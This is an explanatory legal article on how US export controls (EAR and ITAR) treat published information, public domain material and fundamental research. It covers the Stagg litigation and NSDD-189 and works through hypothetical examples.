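# Published information, the public domain and fundamental research in US export control law

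## What do export controls cover, and which information do they leave out?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country. The United States has two main systems. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses, such as machine tools, advanced chips and cultures of dangerous microbes. They also cover some of the less sensitive military equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Each willful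 violation of either set of rules can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Stony Brook University's summary of the statutes. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the civil maximum under the EAR as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, and the dollar figure has not been raised for inflation in 2026.

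Both systems control information as well as goods, because a country that has the drawings for a machine may no longer need to buy the machine. The US government enforces these controls on information. In August 2026, the American subsidiary of the arms maker BAE Systems agreed to pay $36 million over 104 alleged breaches of the ITAR and its parent statute, which the company had itself disclosed. According to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026), the charges included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China, a country for which the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses.

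### What counts as controlled information

*Technology* is the EAR's term for controlled know-how. The definition, which DTSA, the Pentagon's export control office, reproduces in *Technology Definitions*, is information necessary for the "development," "production," "use," operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a spoken instruction or a look inside a machine. One example BIS gives is data for building a type of filter used to grow microbes in bulk.

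Under the ITAR, the corresponding term is *technical data*. eCFR's *Technical data*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines it mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article. Assembly drawings for a torpedo would clearly qualify. The term also includes software directly related to defense articles and any information covered by an invention secrecy order, with which the Patent Office forbids an inventor to disclose an invention.

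To find out how strictly the EAR control an item, an exporter looks up its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of its entry on the Commerce Control List. In 1C351, the entry for human and animal pathogens and toxins, the 1 stands for a category that includes chemicals and microorganisms, the C for materials, and the last three digits for the particular entry. MIT (2026) places African horse sickness virus at 1C351.a.1. An E in second position stands for technology, so the know-how for producing that virus falls under 1E001. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99.

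The control list generally covers only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or characteristics that put an item on the list. A document about a listed item therefore does not automatically fall under a matching E number. Unpublished information that is not "required" is probably EAR99, according to guidance for laboratories in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*.

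### How information gets exported

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current text of the rules, counts any transmission out of the United States as an export, whatever the method. An engineer who emails a controlled drawing to Seoul has exported it, and so has one who flies there with the drawing on a laptop. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under an arms embargo or similar restriction. But giving a foreign colleague the means to decrypt the file requires the same authorization as giving them the file.

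Export controls also cover conversation. Under the EAR, technology is *released* when it is exchanged with a foreign person orally or in writing, in the United States or abroad, or when an inspection reveals it to a foreign person. If a manufacturer has a private method for cladding chemical-plant valves in a corrosion-resistant alloy, an employee who explains it to an Italian counterpart over dinner in Milan has released it. The ITAR work in much the same way. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* requires an American to have a license to disclose technical data to a foreign person, whether in person, by telephone or on paper, unless an exemption applies.

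US law treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a *deemed export*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, justified the rule by arguing that no method of disclosing sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor, which seems right. The rule also explains why universities that may never ship goods employ export control officers.

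The EAR and the ITAR define a person's home country differently. Under the EAR, it is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that the ITAR also count countries whose nationality the person used to hold. A scientist born in China who became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR.

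Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology to a foreign national requires a license only if exporting the same technology to that person's home country would, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The requirement does not apply to green-card holders, or to refugees and others with protected status. The Bureau advises biologists that a foreign national may enter a high-containment laboratory or handle a listed pathogen without a deemed export taking place, provided nobody releases the relevant technology to them. Learning to run a fermenter does not normally involve a deemed export either, because "use" technology, in the entries that control it, means information on all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the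 equipment, and researchers rarely need all six.

### Outside the rules, or inside them without a license

"You don't need a license" can describe two quite different legal positions, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

With some exclusions, the EAR apply to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. These items are "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over them. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and the recipient's intended use. A pencil in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR, but it is classified as EAR99 and its owner can send it to almost anyone without a license.

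Some controlled information, such as know-how for producing pathogens, can go to certain countries without a license. Until December 2023, exporters needed a license to send most listed pathogens, or the technology for producing them, to any country. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about 1,000 such applications for members of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials, and refused none. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) then dropped the requirement for those destinations, but kept it for two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company can now send unpublished production know-how for a listed virus to Germany without a license on chemical or biological weapons grounds. The know-how is still controlled, so forwarding it from Germany to Brazil, which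 is not in the group, would require a license.

An item exported under a *license exception* also stays subject to export controls. The exception permits an export that would otherwise need a license, if the exporter meets its conditions. The ITAR equivalent is an *exemption*. One exemption lets an American university disclose unclassified technical data to a full-time foreign employee, but the employee must have a permanent home in the United States throughout the job, must not be a national of a proscribed country, and must be told in writing not to pass the data to other foreigners.

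Information covered by an *exclusion* from the EAR has no ECCN to look up and no list of forbidden destinations, and it remains excluded when the recipient passes it on. Another agency's rules may still apply, however, and the EAR separately restrict what Americans may do to help foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs.

### The exclusions

Section 734.3(b) of the EAR lists what the regulations leave out. The table shows each entry with its closest counterpart in the ITAR, whose exclusions rest mostly on a single concept, the *public domain*. Here the term means information that is published and generally accessible, whether or not it is under copyright.

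| Outside the EAR | What it covers | ITAR counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Items under another agency's exclusive control | Weapons (State), reactor equipment (Nuclear Regulatory Commission), some nuclear technology (Energy), and a few others | The ITAR apply only to what is on the US Munitions List |
| Printed matter and film | Books, newspapers, maps, sheet music, even calendars and children's painting books | No separate entry; books and periodicals fall under public domain |
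| Published information and software | What the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it further | Public domain |
| Fundamental research | Results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish | Part of public domain, for research at accredited US universities and colleges |
| Teaching | Instruction in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory | General principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities |
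| Patents and standards work | Contents of patents and open applications; some technology that engineers share in order to write a public technical standard | Patents count as public domain; standards work has no counterpart |
| Non-proprietary system descriptions | General accounts of a system that give away no trade secrets | General system descriptions and basic marketing information |
| Telemetry | Data on a spacecraft's condition and raw output from its sensors | Telemetry, under a matching note |

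Some of these entries are outdated. The second row, for example, also covers phonograph records that reproduce the contents of pamphlets. The entries for published information, research, teaching and patents matter far more, and each has its own conditions. In some circumstances, encryption software and computer files from which a machine can make a gun stay controlled even when they are public.

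There are both constitutional and practical reasons to exempt published information from export controls. Requiring a license before publication would be a *prior restraint*, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such restraints to be invalid under the First Amendment. Science also depends on researchers reading and checking one another's work, and a license requirement achieves little once every foreign laboratory can read the journal.

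### One protocol, from inbox to journal

Suppose a veterinary vaccine company in Maryland has a six-page protocol for growing African horse sickness virus. Five of the pages describe methods that any virologist could find in the literature. Page four describes a step that the company developed and keeps secret, which makes the virus grow much better.

The published methods are outside the EAR, wherever the company has written them down. Page four may not be, because the Bureau of Industry and Security advises that 1E001 "might apply" to pathogen know-how that is proprietary and absent from the scientific literature. A cautious company would assume that it does. On that assumption, emailing the protocol to a contract laboratory in São Paulo is an export that needs a license. Emailing it to Munich is also an export, but it needs no license on chemical or biological weapons grounds. Showing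 page four to a Brazilian postdoc on a temporary visa in the Maryland laboratory is a deemed export to Brazil and also needs a license. Giving it to an American colleague there is not an export.

Suppose the company now decides it would rather have the scientific credit and writes the method up for a journal. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts a manuscript as published as soon as its author submits it to journal editors or reviewers, or to co-authors at home or abroad, intending the information to become public if the journal accepts it. The company can therefore email the draft, including page four, to a Brazilian co-author without a license. Once the article appears, anyone may forward it, translate it or read it to a visiting delegation.

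Page four's legal status changed because the company decided to make the method public. The text stayed the same, and its technical content and any danger it poses did not affect the change. The exclusion covers only information and software, so if the co-author in São Paulo asks for a sample of the virus to try the method on, the company must still apply for a license to send it.

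## When is information "published" under the Commerce Department's rules?

Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, technology or software counts as *published* once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," meaning that people who get it are free to pass it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives this as the rule in force in August 2026.

The five examples that follow the definition are not exhaustive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), the proposal behind the present text, explained that the words "such as through" introduce representative examples. Factory tours are not among the five, but BIS advises that technology that visitors learn on a tour may count as published if the tour is open to everyone, including competitors, and any fee is reasonably related to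 the cost of running it.

The definition covers only "unclassified" technology and software, meaning technology and software that are not officially secret. Exporters also speak of "classifying" an item when they look up its ECCN, but that is a different sense of the word. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines unclassified information as information not classified under Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on national security secrets, or a comparable earlier or later order. Know-how under a strict ECCN such as 1E001 can therefore be unclassified, and its owner can publish it. But a classified missile design does not become "published" when someone leaks it to a newspaper, even if many people read it.

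Two further paragraphs keep some published material subject to the EAR. Paragraph (b) covers encryption software, unless its source code meets conditions set elsewhere in the regulations. Paragraph (c) covers files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver.

### The five listed routes

The first route is a subscription that any individual can obtain or buy. Most journals and trade magazines qualify this way.

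The second is a library or other public collection. BIS regards university libraries as open to the public, and a library that controls entry to prevent theft or protect its users still counts as public. But the document has to be in the library. BIS gives the example of a PhD thesis on controlled technology that the university holds but does not make readily available in its library. The thesis is not published, so its author may need a license to send a copy to a colleague overseas, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research.

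Conferences are the third route to publication, and attendance can be restricted. BIS has said that a speaker needs no license for a prestigious meeting that admits only invited leaders in the field. Organizers may select people for their scientific competence or experience, or take the first who apply. They may charge a fee reasonably related to the cost of the conference and forbid recordings, but if they forbid notes, the conference is no longer open. Before 2016, the regulation itself contained these tests. It now requires only "unlimited distribution" at a gathering "generally accessible to the interested public", and the details remain in BIS's published answers.

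The fourth route is public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public. The old text mentioned "electronic, or any other media" but not the internet. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the new wording, one commenter called it a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the file to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS reported both objections in the preamble, or official explanation, to its final rule of June 3, 2016, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but made no change. It confirmed that anything published as the section describes is not subject to the EAR, and that includes a file on an obscure public page.

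The fifth route, submission with the intention of publishing, covered the vaccine company's draft article. The earlier rule applied to papers sent to journal editors, reviewers and conference organizers. The 2016 rule added co-authors and researchers conducting fundamental research, and it now lists datasets, algorithms and images alongside manuscripts. The intention has to be real, so a company that sends process data to a foreign customer with no plan to publish it cannot use this route by labelling the data a draft. The text does not settle what happens if every journal rejects the paper and the author gives up. The natural reading is that the original submissions stay lawful, while later transfers need some other justification.

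### The price test, and its quiet removal

Until September 2016, information could remain subject to export controls because its price was too high. In the 2012 edition of its rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated books, periodicals and electronic publications as published if they were free or sold for no more than "the cost of reproduction and distribution". The same price limit applied to software.

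A supplement to the regulations gave the example of a consulting firm that sold handbooks on designing and building integrated circuit plants. Each might cost $500 to publish and sell for about $15,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that the handbooks were subject to the EAR and that the firm would need a license or a license exception to export them. Elsewhere in the supplement, BIS reasoned that someone who sells at cost "receives nothing for the inherent value of the information." An at-cost price could include overhead and a normal profit on printing and distribution, but nothing for developing or acquiring the know-how.

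The cap was easy to get around, because information in a public library was outside the EAR however much copies sold for. The consulting firm could apparently have given one handbook to a public library and gone on charging $15,000 for the rest.

The current text refers to anyone who wants "to obtain or purchase" the information and sets no limit on the price. If the firm now sells its handbook to anyone who wants it and lets buyers share the contents, the handbook is published. Selling only to chosen clients, or making buyers promise secrecy, would mean that it is not published.

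BIS does not seem to have announced this as a change. In both the proposal and the final rule, it described the new definition as a simpler version of the old one with the same scope, and its discussion of "published" in the final rule does not mention price. Thirty commenters objected to removing the supplement from the regulations, some because website guidance would carry less weight. BIS replied that none had identified a substantive provision missing from the new text, and promised to put all the supplement's content into its online answers. The answers it issued for September 1, 2016 leave out the handbook and the questions about software prices.

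BIS said the scope had not changed, so one could argue that the price test survives. I would not give this argument much weight, and a court probably would not either, because BIS deleted the cap from the text of the regulation. But the old test still appears in compliance guidance. Arizona State University's *Question 2(b)*, a guide for its researchers, still describes publications as free or priced at no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution. BIS's own current page about encryption illustrates public availability with free apps and free downloads.

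### Six common cases

| Case | Published? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paywalled journal | Yes | Anyone can subscribe |
| Preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | Yes, once posted on a public server | Unlimited distribution online |
| Public code repository | Yes, apart from the encryption and firearm rules | Unlimited distribution online |
| Site with free registration | Probably, if anyone can register | Works like an open subscription |
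| Members-only mailing list | Usually not | The public cannot join |
| File under a non-disclosure agreement | No | The recipient may not pass it on |

BIS has said that copyright is not a restriction on further dissemination under the rule, and neither are ordinary property rights in the paper or disk. A journal subscriber can explain the method in an article to anyone, even if posting the PDF would infringe the publisher's rights.

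Much the same reasoning should cover code under an open-source license. At least under the encryption rules, Skadden's *US Implements Regulation* (2016) notes, encryption source code can count as publicly available even when companies must pay a royalty to make or sell products developed with it.

Contractual limits on disclosure are harder to assess than copyright. Suppose a company sells a database of alloy measurements to anyone who will pay, but forbids customers to disclose the measurements. Copyright does not protect bare facts, so this restriction comes from the contract alone, and BIS's answer about copyright does not cover it. The best guide may be the rule on conferences, which lets organizers ban recordings but requires them to allow notes. That rule suggests that the data could still count as published if the contract only banned redistributing the database file, but would remain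 subject to the EAR if the contract banned telling anyone the melting points. BIS has not said so in its published answers, and the same uncertainty applies to the custom licenses attached to some AI models.

For sites that require registration, the closest official guidance is an old BIS answer about electronic bulletin boards. BIS considered information on them publicly available if its owner or originator had uploaded it without charging, and if any subscriber "in a given community" could join, whatever the subscription cost. BIS removed that answer along with the supplement, but the current wording on subscriptions supports the same conclusion. Requiring an email address should not prevent information from counting as published if the site admits everyone who registers. The information is less likely to qualify if staff review each applicant and turn some away, because the site then resembles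 a private group.

Before 2016, the reference to a "community" also made it easier to treat information sent to a mailing list as published, because general distribution to people interested in a subject, such as those in a scientific discipline, could be enough. The present definition refers to "the public", although conferences need only be accessible to "the interested public". There is a reasonable argument that information sent to a list any metallurgist can join on request is published, but the argument is weak for a list limited to employees of six member companies.

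The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came close to addressing closed groups in 2019, after it restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, whose engineers worked alongside Americans in the bodies that write technical standards. In its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), BIS advised that sharing controlled technology with Huawei in those bodies needed authorization unless the technology had been made available to the public without restrictions. The law firm Procopio reported that BIS's examples of prohibited activities included non-public working groups. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer at Akin Gump, took a more relaxed view and told FreightWaves that most releases in standards work were "clearly published". BIS rescinded the opinion in June 2020, when it issued a special rule for standards organizations.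 Standards work now has its own exclusion, which does not cover an ordinary private mailing list.

Information shared only under a non-disclosure agreement is clearly not published, but an agreement does not change the status of information that is already published. If a company stamps "confidential" on a page copied from a textbook, the contents are still published, and a recipient who sends them abroad may breach the agreement but does not violate the EAR.

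### Is the first posting itself an export?

The definition is in the past tense and covers technology that *has been* made available. Suppose the vaccine company posts page four of its protocol on its website instead of publishing it in a journal. Page four was controlled technology until it was posted. Under a literal reading of the rule, the posting might therefore be an unlicensed export, because the exclusion would apply only once the page was available.

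In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered a question about a scientist sending a paper on controlled technology to a foreign publisher. It said that the EAR do not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question", and nothing in its reasoning is limited to journals. Another answer concerns researchers at a government-owned laboratory whose results do not qualify as fundamental research. They need a license or an exception to share controlled results with foreign nationals, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public."

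The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) had taken the same position on software. It stated that a company does not violate the EAR by posting "mass market" encryption software, the kind sold to ordinary consumers, for free and anonymous download, even though anyone in the world may download it. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* (2011) quotes the reason, which was that there were "no regulatory restrictions on making such software 'publicly available'".

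The 2016 revision complicates this slightly, because BIS shortened the old exclusion for information that was "already published or will be published" to "are published". I doubt that BIS wanted to control first postings, though the new wording could suggest it. BIS had described its proposed edits to that paragraph as minor, and its answer about "the transaction in question" took effect on the same day as the shorter text. One commenter had also complained that, under the new definition, publishing controlled technology seemed to free it from control, and BIS did not dispute this.

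The deleted words may still matter to someone who shares information before publishing it. A company that planned to post a design the following month could once have emailed it to a customer in Brazil and argued that it "will be published." That argument is now much weaker, so the company would do better to post the design first or to show that the email was itself a submission for publication.

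Most of this protection depends on guidance. Only the provision for manuscripts explicitly covers information that the public cannot yet see, and BIS has called its questions and answers "illustrative rather than regulatory". BIS could revise them more easily than the regulation, as commenters pointed out when they asked it to keep the supplement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said less about people who post information that isn't theirs. The old bulletin board answer assumed that the owner or originator had uploaded the information. The current definition has no such condition. When a commenter pointed this out, BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. In the same document, BIS explained that a hacker who breaks into a database and transfers controlled technology to himself or someone else has caused its release and needs the same authorization as an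 exporter. A foreign hacker who steals a controlled design and posts it online could therefore have violated the Export Administration Regulations before the design became public.

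## How does the State Department's "public domain" rule for weapons data differ?

The ITAR's *public domain* exclusion is narrower than the EAR's exclusion for published information. Section 120.34, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), lists eight ways information can qualify. Until 2022 this definition was in section 120.11, the number that most court decisions and commentary use.

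### Eight routes, mostly on paper

The list of public domain sources includes newsstands and bookstores, subscriptions that anyone can buy, publications with second-class mailing privileges (a US postal rate for periodicals), and libraries that are open to the public or from which the public can obtain documents. Patents available at any patent office also count. An engineer who finds a missile component described in a trade magazine can therefore explain it to a foreign colleague without a license.

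Conferences qualify only if they take place in the United States, are generally accessible to the public and allow unlimited distribution. The EAR have no such geographical condition. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) mentions a group of American scientists who could not deliver their papers on rocket propulsion and re-entry at a space technology conference in Madrid because the State Department refused them licenses.

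The seventh route is "public release" in any form, such as a book, speech or website, after approval by the "cognizant" government agency (the one responsible for the information). It is the only route whose wording requires approval. The eighth is fundamental research at accredited American universities and colleges, which has its own conditions.

The definition does not mention the internet, and it lacks the words "such as", which make the EAR's list open-ended. According to Midpage's summary of *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State* (2019), Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York ruled that an online library can count as a library, but that the internet as a whole is not a public-domain source. Midpage notes that she also treated the eight routes as a complete list. On that reading, someone who wants to post weapons data on an ordinary website can usually use only the seventh route, which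 requires approval.

| | EAR: "published" | ITAR: "public domain" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of list | Open-ended, with five examples | Closed, with eight routes |
| Conferences | In any country | Only in the United States |
| Public websites | Named as an example | Not mentioned |
| Drafts sent to editors or co-authors | Published, if the author intends publication | No equivalent |
| Government approval | None | Part of the "public release" route; DDTC's position is that all technical data needs it before publication |

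### Does an author need permission to publish?

DDTC holds that nobody may put technical data into the public domain by any route without authorization. Its argument depends on the definition of an export, which includes disclosing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. A book or a website will have foreign readers, so on this view anyone who publishes controlled data is exporting it. The rule also has a practical purpose, because without it a company that could not get a license to send missile drawings to a foreign customer could post the drawings online and email the customer a link.

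Critics answer that this is a licensing system for speech, because it also applies to an American author who has no foreign customer and just wants to publish. Stagg, P.C. (2017), a law firm that specializes in export controls, made this argument in a petition to the Supreme Court. It complained that the government could deny a license for any reason, that it had no meaningful deadline for deciding, and that the rules prohibited judicial review. The Court declined to hear the case.

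The Justice Department had made similar objections almost 40 years earlier, in a dispute about cryptography. Code-making devices were then on the Munitions List. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about a conference planned at Cornell University, warning that participants in the cryptography sessions could face severe criminal penalties unless the institute first obtained licenses from the State Department. The employee apparently had no formal authorization to send the letter. Pierce reports that Stanford's lawyers then told a graduate student that the university might not cover a student's legal costs as it would a professor's, so the student's faculty adviser presented the paper instead.

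President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the ITAR could lawfully restrict such work. In an internal, nonbinding opinion of May 11, 1978, the Office concluded that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by scientists in the private sector.

The Office did not rule out licensing altogether. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) recounts two changes that might have made the licensing system for cryptographic information constitutional. The State Department would have needed more precise standards for granting and denying licenses, and the government would have had to seek prompt judicial review whenever it blocked a disclosure.

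### How the State Department changed the text

In a December 1980 draft, the State Department tried to narrow the rules rather than add court review. Under the draft, disclosing most kinds of technical data to a foreigner inside the United States would have been an export only if the speaker knew, or had reason to know, that the data would leave the country.

Theodore Olson, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed the draft in 1981 and called it a significant improvement. He thought the government could require a license from an American who agrees to help a foreign company build weapons, because the technical advice is then part of conduct the government may regulate. A court had accepted much the same reasoning in the case of Edler Industries, an aerospace firm that gave a French company technical help after the State Department refused Edler a license. Olson also expected courts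 to uphold licensing for material that promotes the sale of arms or technical data.

But the draft could still apply to a university lecturer, or to an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. Olson concluded that the government generally could not require such people to get a license merely because a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. An immediate and grave threat to national security might justify an exception.

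The State Department's next draft, in 1984, defined "public domain" and excluded it from technical data altogether. The definition covered only information available through bookstores and newsstands, subscriptions, second-class mail or libraries. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), again saw an improvement and again had constitutional doubts. Under this draft, a university employee would still have needed written consent to disclose technical data to a foreign student, a friend or a visitor at a seminar. The Office saw no constitutionally significant difference between requiring consent and requiring a license. The same point applies to DDTC's present position, under which an author may seek "authorization" from several agencies instead of a formal export license.

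The State Department later expanded the four routes to the present eight but did not adopt the safeguards that the Office had suggested in 1978. As of 2020, the ITAR allowed the State Department to deny a license whenever it considered this "advisable" and excluded its licensing decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court.

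### The 2015 proposal

On June 3, 2015, the State and Commerce Departments published companion proposals to bring their definitions closer together. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) called the department's own list of routes "unnecessarily limiting in scope" and proposed replacing it with essentially the EAR test. Public websites, conferences abroad, and manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors or editors for publication would have qualified.

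A new paragraph (b) would have taken much of this back. Technical data would not have been in the public domain if someone had made it public without authorization from one of the following:

- DDTC
- the Defense Department's Office of Security Review
- the relevant government contracting authority
- another US official with authority to release it

The paragraph would have applied "whether or not developed with government funding", so a company would have needed permission to publish a design it had paid for itself. Fundamental research results, principles commonly taught in schools and the contents of patents would have needed no authorization. Another amendment would have defined making technical data available on a public network as an export, and a third would have penalized people who knowingly passed on data that others had released without approval.

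The State Department maintained that the requirements of paragraph (b) were "not new" and only made an existing duty more explicit. On that view, authors needed approval whether or not the department adopted the proposal. The central dispute is whether that view was right or the proposal would have created a new restriction on publishing.

The department took comments until August 3, 2015. Some people asked whether they would need approval to republish information from books and academic journals. The department later answered on its website that no approval was needed to republish material from printed books and periodicals in bookstores and public libraries. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, objected on Export Law Blog that the approval requirement "eats up the entire definition". Someone who finds a picture of a fighter jet online cannot tell whether an official authorized its release. Burns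 also pointed out that the proposal had no time limit, so a defense company might have to seek approval for everything it had ever posted.

The definition never took effect, although Burns had expected it to. The State Department (2016) issued an interim final rule that revised "export" and "reexport" and added definitions of "release" and "retransfer". It left the remaining definitions, including "public domain", to "separate rulemakings", where it promised to address the comments on them. It also postponed the provision on public networks, noting that existing controls would stay in place. BIS completed its new definition of "published" on the same day, so the two agencies now agree much more closely on what an export is than on what counts as public.

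The separate rulemaking on "public domain" does not seem to have begun. When the State Department reorganized the ITAR in 2022, it moved the definition to section 120.34 but kept the old wording. It has returned to other parts of the 2015 package, with a new proposal on "defense services" (State Department, 2024). *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) lists ten rules that DDTC planned for the following year, none of which concerns "public domain". The department's rulemaking in 2026 has included a proposal to reduce reporting burdens (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2026) and a rule on civil aircraft fitted with survivability equipment.

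### What the Stagg case settled

Stagg, P.C. sued the State Department in October 2015. The firm wanted to teach people about the ITAR using weapons data that was available in bookstores and libraries but never authorized for release by the government. It asked for an injunction to stop the government from requiring approval before anyone put privately generated, unclassified information into the public domain. Judge Shira Scheindlin refused in 2016 because the injunction would also have let people disclose sensitive weapons data that nobody had yet published.

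Judge Failla, who took over the case, rejected the State Department's reading of its own definition in 2019. The ITAR "nowhere" made prior authorization a condition of public-domain status, the judge wrote in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. The federal appeals court in New York agreed on this point. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, Judge Leval (2020) wrote that published information available through a listed route is in the public domain, and that the department's contrary 2015 statement "has no effect". The court dismissed the case as moot because the firm did not need a license for what it planned to do, and it did not decide whether the licensing system was constitutional.

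The critics have the better reading of the definition, because there would be little reason to mention approval in the seventh route if every route already required it. But the firm wanted to repeat what others had published, and the ruling does not give an author a clear right to disclose unpublished technical data for the first time. DDTC can still argue that the first disclosure is an export, whatever the legal status of the information afterwards.

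Its argument is strongest for the internet. According to Midpage, Failla held that uploading controlled data to a public site can be an export. The appeals court vacated that judgment, and Leval did not decide which online sources qualify, because the firm's complaint had mentioned only bookstores and libraries. It is also unresolved whether the First Amendment allows the government to require a license from an author with no foreign customer, though the Justice Department's opinions from 1978 to 1984 suggest that it often does not.

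### One engineer, two sets of design notes

Suppose an engineer has unclassified design notes for a vibration sensor on the Commerce Control List. The notes contain controlled technology and did not come from fundamental research, and the engineer's employer is willing to give them away. Once the engineer posts them on a website that anyone can read, they are published under the EAR, and BIS's guidance is that the posting itself needs no license. The engineer could also have presented them at an open conference in Munich, or sent a draft to a German co-author for a journal article.

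The engineer then writes similar notes for a missile part on the US Munitions List. The notes are again unclassified, and the employer again agrees to publication. This time, posting them is risky, because the only route into the public domain that clearly covers an ordinary website requires approval from the responsible agency. The engineer should first ask for approval from DDTC or another office with authority to release the notes, such as the Defense Department's security reviewers. If the office approves, the engineer can post the notes and anyone can share them. DDTC would regard posting them without approval as an unauthorized export.

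The engineer's other options are little better. Presenting at an open conference in Munich does not qualify, and emailing a draft to the German co-author is an export even if a journal has asked for the article. Presenting at an open conference in Denver fits the wording of the sixth route, but DDTC would still expect the engineer to get approval first.

The engineer could also print the notes as a booklet and sell it in bookstores. Under Leval's reading, the contents would then be in the public domain, and a customer could republish them without a license. But DDTC could still treat the engineer's original publication as an unlicensed export.

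## What is NSDD-189, and does it still hold?

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) is a one-page order that President Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. If national security requires control over the results, the funding agency must classify them. Otherwise researchers are free to publish, unless a statute restricts them. The EAR and the ITAR implement this policy through their exclusions for fundamental research.

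No president appears to have revoked or amended the directive, and American researchers can still publish their results. But Congress and the Defense Department increasingly restrict whom they may work with.

### Soviet technology collection and the Corson report

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 *Physics Today* editorial, traces the debate to the Bucy report of 1976, by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The panel worried more that the Soviet Union would learn how to make American machines than that it would buy them. The dispute reached scientific meetings in August 1982, when authors withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego after Defense Department officials objected.

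That year the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. According to NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), the study concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. The directive also warns that the problem might grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

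People usually sum up the Corson panel's advice as "high walls around narrow areas". The panel opposed any restriction on university research unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between the science and its application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
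- The United States was the only source, or any other friendly countries that had it guarded it equally well.

If research met every condition but still didn't justify classification, the panel would have accepted milder limits. An agency could have kept nationals of designated countries off the project and asked to see manuscripts when the authors sent them to a publisher.

The report did not settle the matter inside the government. In 1983 the White House ordered a new study of how to stop strategic technology from reaching Communist countries. A March 1985 letter from the CIA's released files (CIA, 1985) supports a plan to deny the Soviet Union sensitive information it was getting through NTIS, the federal service that distributes technical reports. Reagan issued his directive six months later.

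### Classify it or leave it alone

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product utilization, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The definition depends on how the results are normally treated, so a project on heat-resistant alloys can qualify even if the alloys would be useful in a jet engine.

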